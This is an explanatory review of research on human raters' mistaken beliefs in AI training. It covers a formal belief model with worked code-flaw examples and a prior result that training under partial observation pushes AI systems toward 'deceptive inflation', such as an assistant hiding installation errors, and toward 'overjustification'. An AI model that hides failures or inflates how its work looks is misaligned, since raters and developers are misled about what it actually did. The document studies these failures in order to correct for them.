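A second study followed 110 of these users as they talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. The proposed chain was significant every week. For example, the indirect effect of perceived agency on attachment, through the sense of a relationship and then engagement, was between 0.33 and 0.45 standard deviations. But repeating the same analysis each week doesn't test the order of the steps. A better test would check whether a stronger sense of a relationship in week 1 predicts more engagement in week 2 among people who were equally engaged in week 1, then repeat the analysis with the two variables swapped.

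Even that test would have to account for stable differences between people, which were large in this study. How people rated their own companion strongly predicted how they rated the new chatbot. Someone who readily bonds with chatbots, or who just tends to give high answers, could score high on all the variables every week. People who were less engaged were also more likely to leave the study, and only 84 remained in week 4. Hwang and colleagues say their analyses don't allow strong causal conclusions.

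### Ratings as responses to what the rater believes the AI did

Raters' false beliefs are a practical problem in alignment research because developers train AI models on human ratings. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when it had only moved in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such a rating as a judgment of the behavior the rater believed she saw. If she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her rating is good evidence that she values grasping.

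Their model has four main ingredients:

- *Features* are the properties of an AI's behavior that the rater cares about.
- The *ontology* gives the true strength of each feature in each possible behavior.
- The *feature belief function* gives the strength that the rater believes each feature has, based on what she observes.
- The *reward object* gives the value that she places on one unit of each feature.

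The true value of a behavior and the rating it receives are then two sums over the same features:

True value = Σ (true strength of feature × value of feature)

Rating = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

To illustrate the problem, Lang and Forré describe a rater who overlooks a security flaw in computer code. A simpler version with invented numbers has only two features, whether the code works and whether it has a flaw. The rater values working code at +3 and a flaw at −5.

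| Code | True features (works, flaw) | Believed features | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: works, with a hidden flaw | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| B: does half the task safely | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C: works, with an obvious flaw | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 | −2 |

Code A gets the highest rating although its true value is as low as C's. A developer who has only the ratings of A and B, and assumes that the rater saw everything, would solve 3 = works + flaw and 1.5 = 0.5 × works. This gives works = 3 and flaw = 0, so the developer would conclude that flaws do no harm.

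A developer who knows the rater's beliefs avoids this mistake. From the ratings of A and B, the developer can infer only that working code is worth 3. A flaw could be worth −5, 0 or +5, because the rater never thought she saw one in either. The rating of C gives 3 + flaw = −2, so a flaw is worth −5. The developer can then calculate that A is worth −2, even though the rater thinks it is good.

More generally, if the developer knows nothing in advance about the values, the ratings determine the true value of every possible behavior exactly when each combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believes she saw. Lang and Forré call such a model *complete*. Prior knowledge about the values can sometimes compensate for an incomplete model. In one of their examples, a child rates stories, and the developer knows that children who like scary stories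 dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa. The developer can then infer from the child's ratings how she feels about scariness, even though none of the stories she rated was scary.

When a model is incomplete, some changes to the features' values would alter the true value of some behavior but leave all the ratings the same. These changes make up the remaining ambiguity, and collecting more ratings of A and B would not reduce it.

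Completeness guarantees the right answer only if ratings contain no error. Suppose that instead of code C, the rater sees working code in which she suspects a slight flaw, with a believed strength of 0.1. Her rating should be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which gives the correct value of −0.5/0.1 = −5. If she gives 2.8, the developer would calculate −0.2/0.1 = −2. Real ratings often vary by far more than 0.3 points, so developers need raters to notice some flaws clearly.

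### The earlier result on hidden errors

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see only part of what an AI does. A rater assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could explain what she sees, and tends to choose the behavior with the higher expected value. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no error may think the installation went well, so training rewards the assistant for hiding failures.

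They compared the behavior that such training favors with the behavior that would be best for the rater. They proved that if the same events always look the same to the rater, training leads to at least one of two problems whenever the two behaviors differ in value. The AI may make its results look better than they are, which they call *deceptive inflation*. It may also sacrifice real value to make a good impression, such as by filling the screen with detailed logs to reassure the user, which they call *overjustification*.

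If raters saw everything, the developer could use their comparisons between behaviors to recover each behavior's true value up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behavior is best. When raters see only part of what happens, she may be unable to recover the true values even if she knows exactly what they believe.

Lang and Forré replaced probabilities over whole courses of events with a short list of believed features, which is closer to how people think. They acknowledge that nobody has such a list for a real rater. A developer could instead use a broader model if it is complete and can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the rater's own model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models. Other researchers have translated some of these representations into concepts that people understand, but it is not yet known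 whether the translations also capture people's mistaken beliefs.

### Fitting a belief model to real raters

Both kinds of model link beliefs to ratings, but researchers start from different information:

| | Structural equation model | Belief model in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' beliefs | Inferred from their answers | Known for every output |
| True features of the output | Not needed | Known |
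| Weight of each belief in the rating | Estimated | Estimated, and read as the rater's values |
| Other influences on the rating | Direct paths and random error | None |

Lang and Forré assume full mediation with no confounding. In their model, the AI's behavior affects the rating only through the features that the rater believes are present. This assumption fixes the causal direction, from believed features to rating, but only within the model. Leniency that adds the same amount to every rating does no harm if the developer only compares outputs. A halo effect in reported beliefs is more serious, because the developer would then misjudge both the raters' beliefs and their values.

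To fit the model to real people, a developer would need at least three kinds of data on the same outputs: the true features, from tests or expert checks; the features raters believe are present; and the ratings. The outputs must include clear cases in which raters notice each important feature, as with code C.

Hosking and colleagues' experiment on assertive language came close to supplying all three. In about 22% of assertive answers and 5% of cautious ones, crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers had marked. If noticing an error lowers a quality score by one point, then under the belief model the missed errors would inflate the average score by 0.22 points for assertive answers and 0.05 points for cautious ones. A developer could use these figures to correct the scores, but not precisely, because the researchers checked too few answers.

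The one-point drop in quality score from noticing an error is the hardest part to establish. A regression of quality scores on perceived errors could be confounded. A developer could instead take answers with an error that most raters miss and point out the error to a random half of the raters. With a standard deviation of 1.4 and independent ratings, she would need about 750 ratings to estimate the effect of noticing it to within 0.2 points.

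The same experiment could test whether the list of features is complete enough. Raters may give assertive answers high scores because they miss errors in them or because they like the tone, and a model without tone as a feature would attribute both effects to beliefs about accuracy. If assertive answers still score higher than cautious ones after raters learn about every error in both, missed errors can't be the whole explanation.
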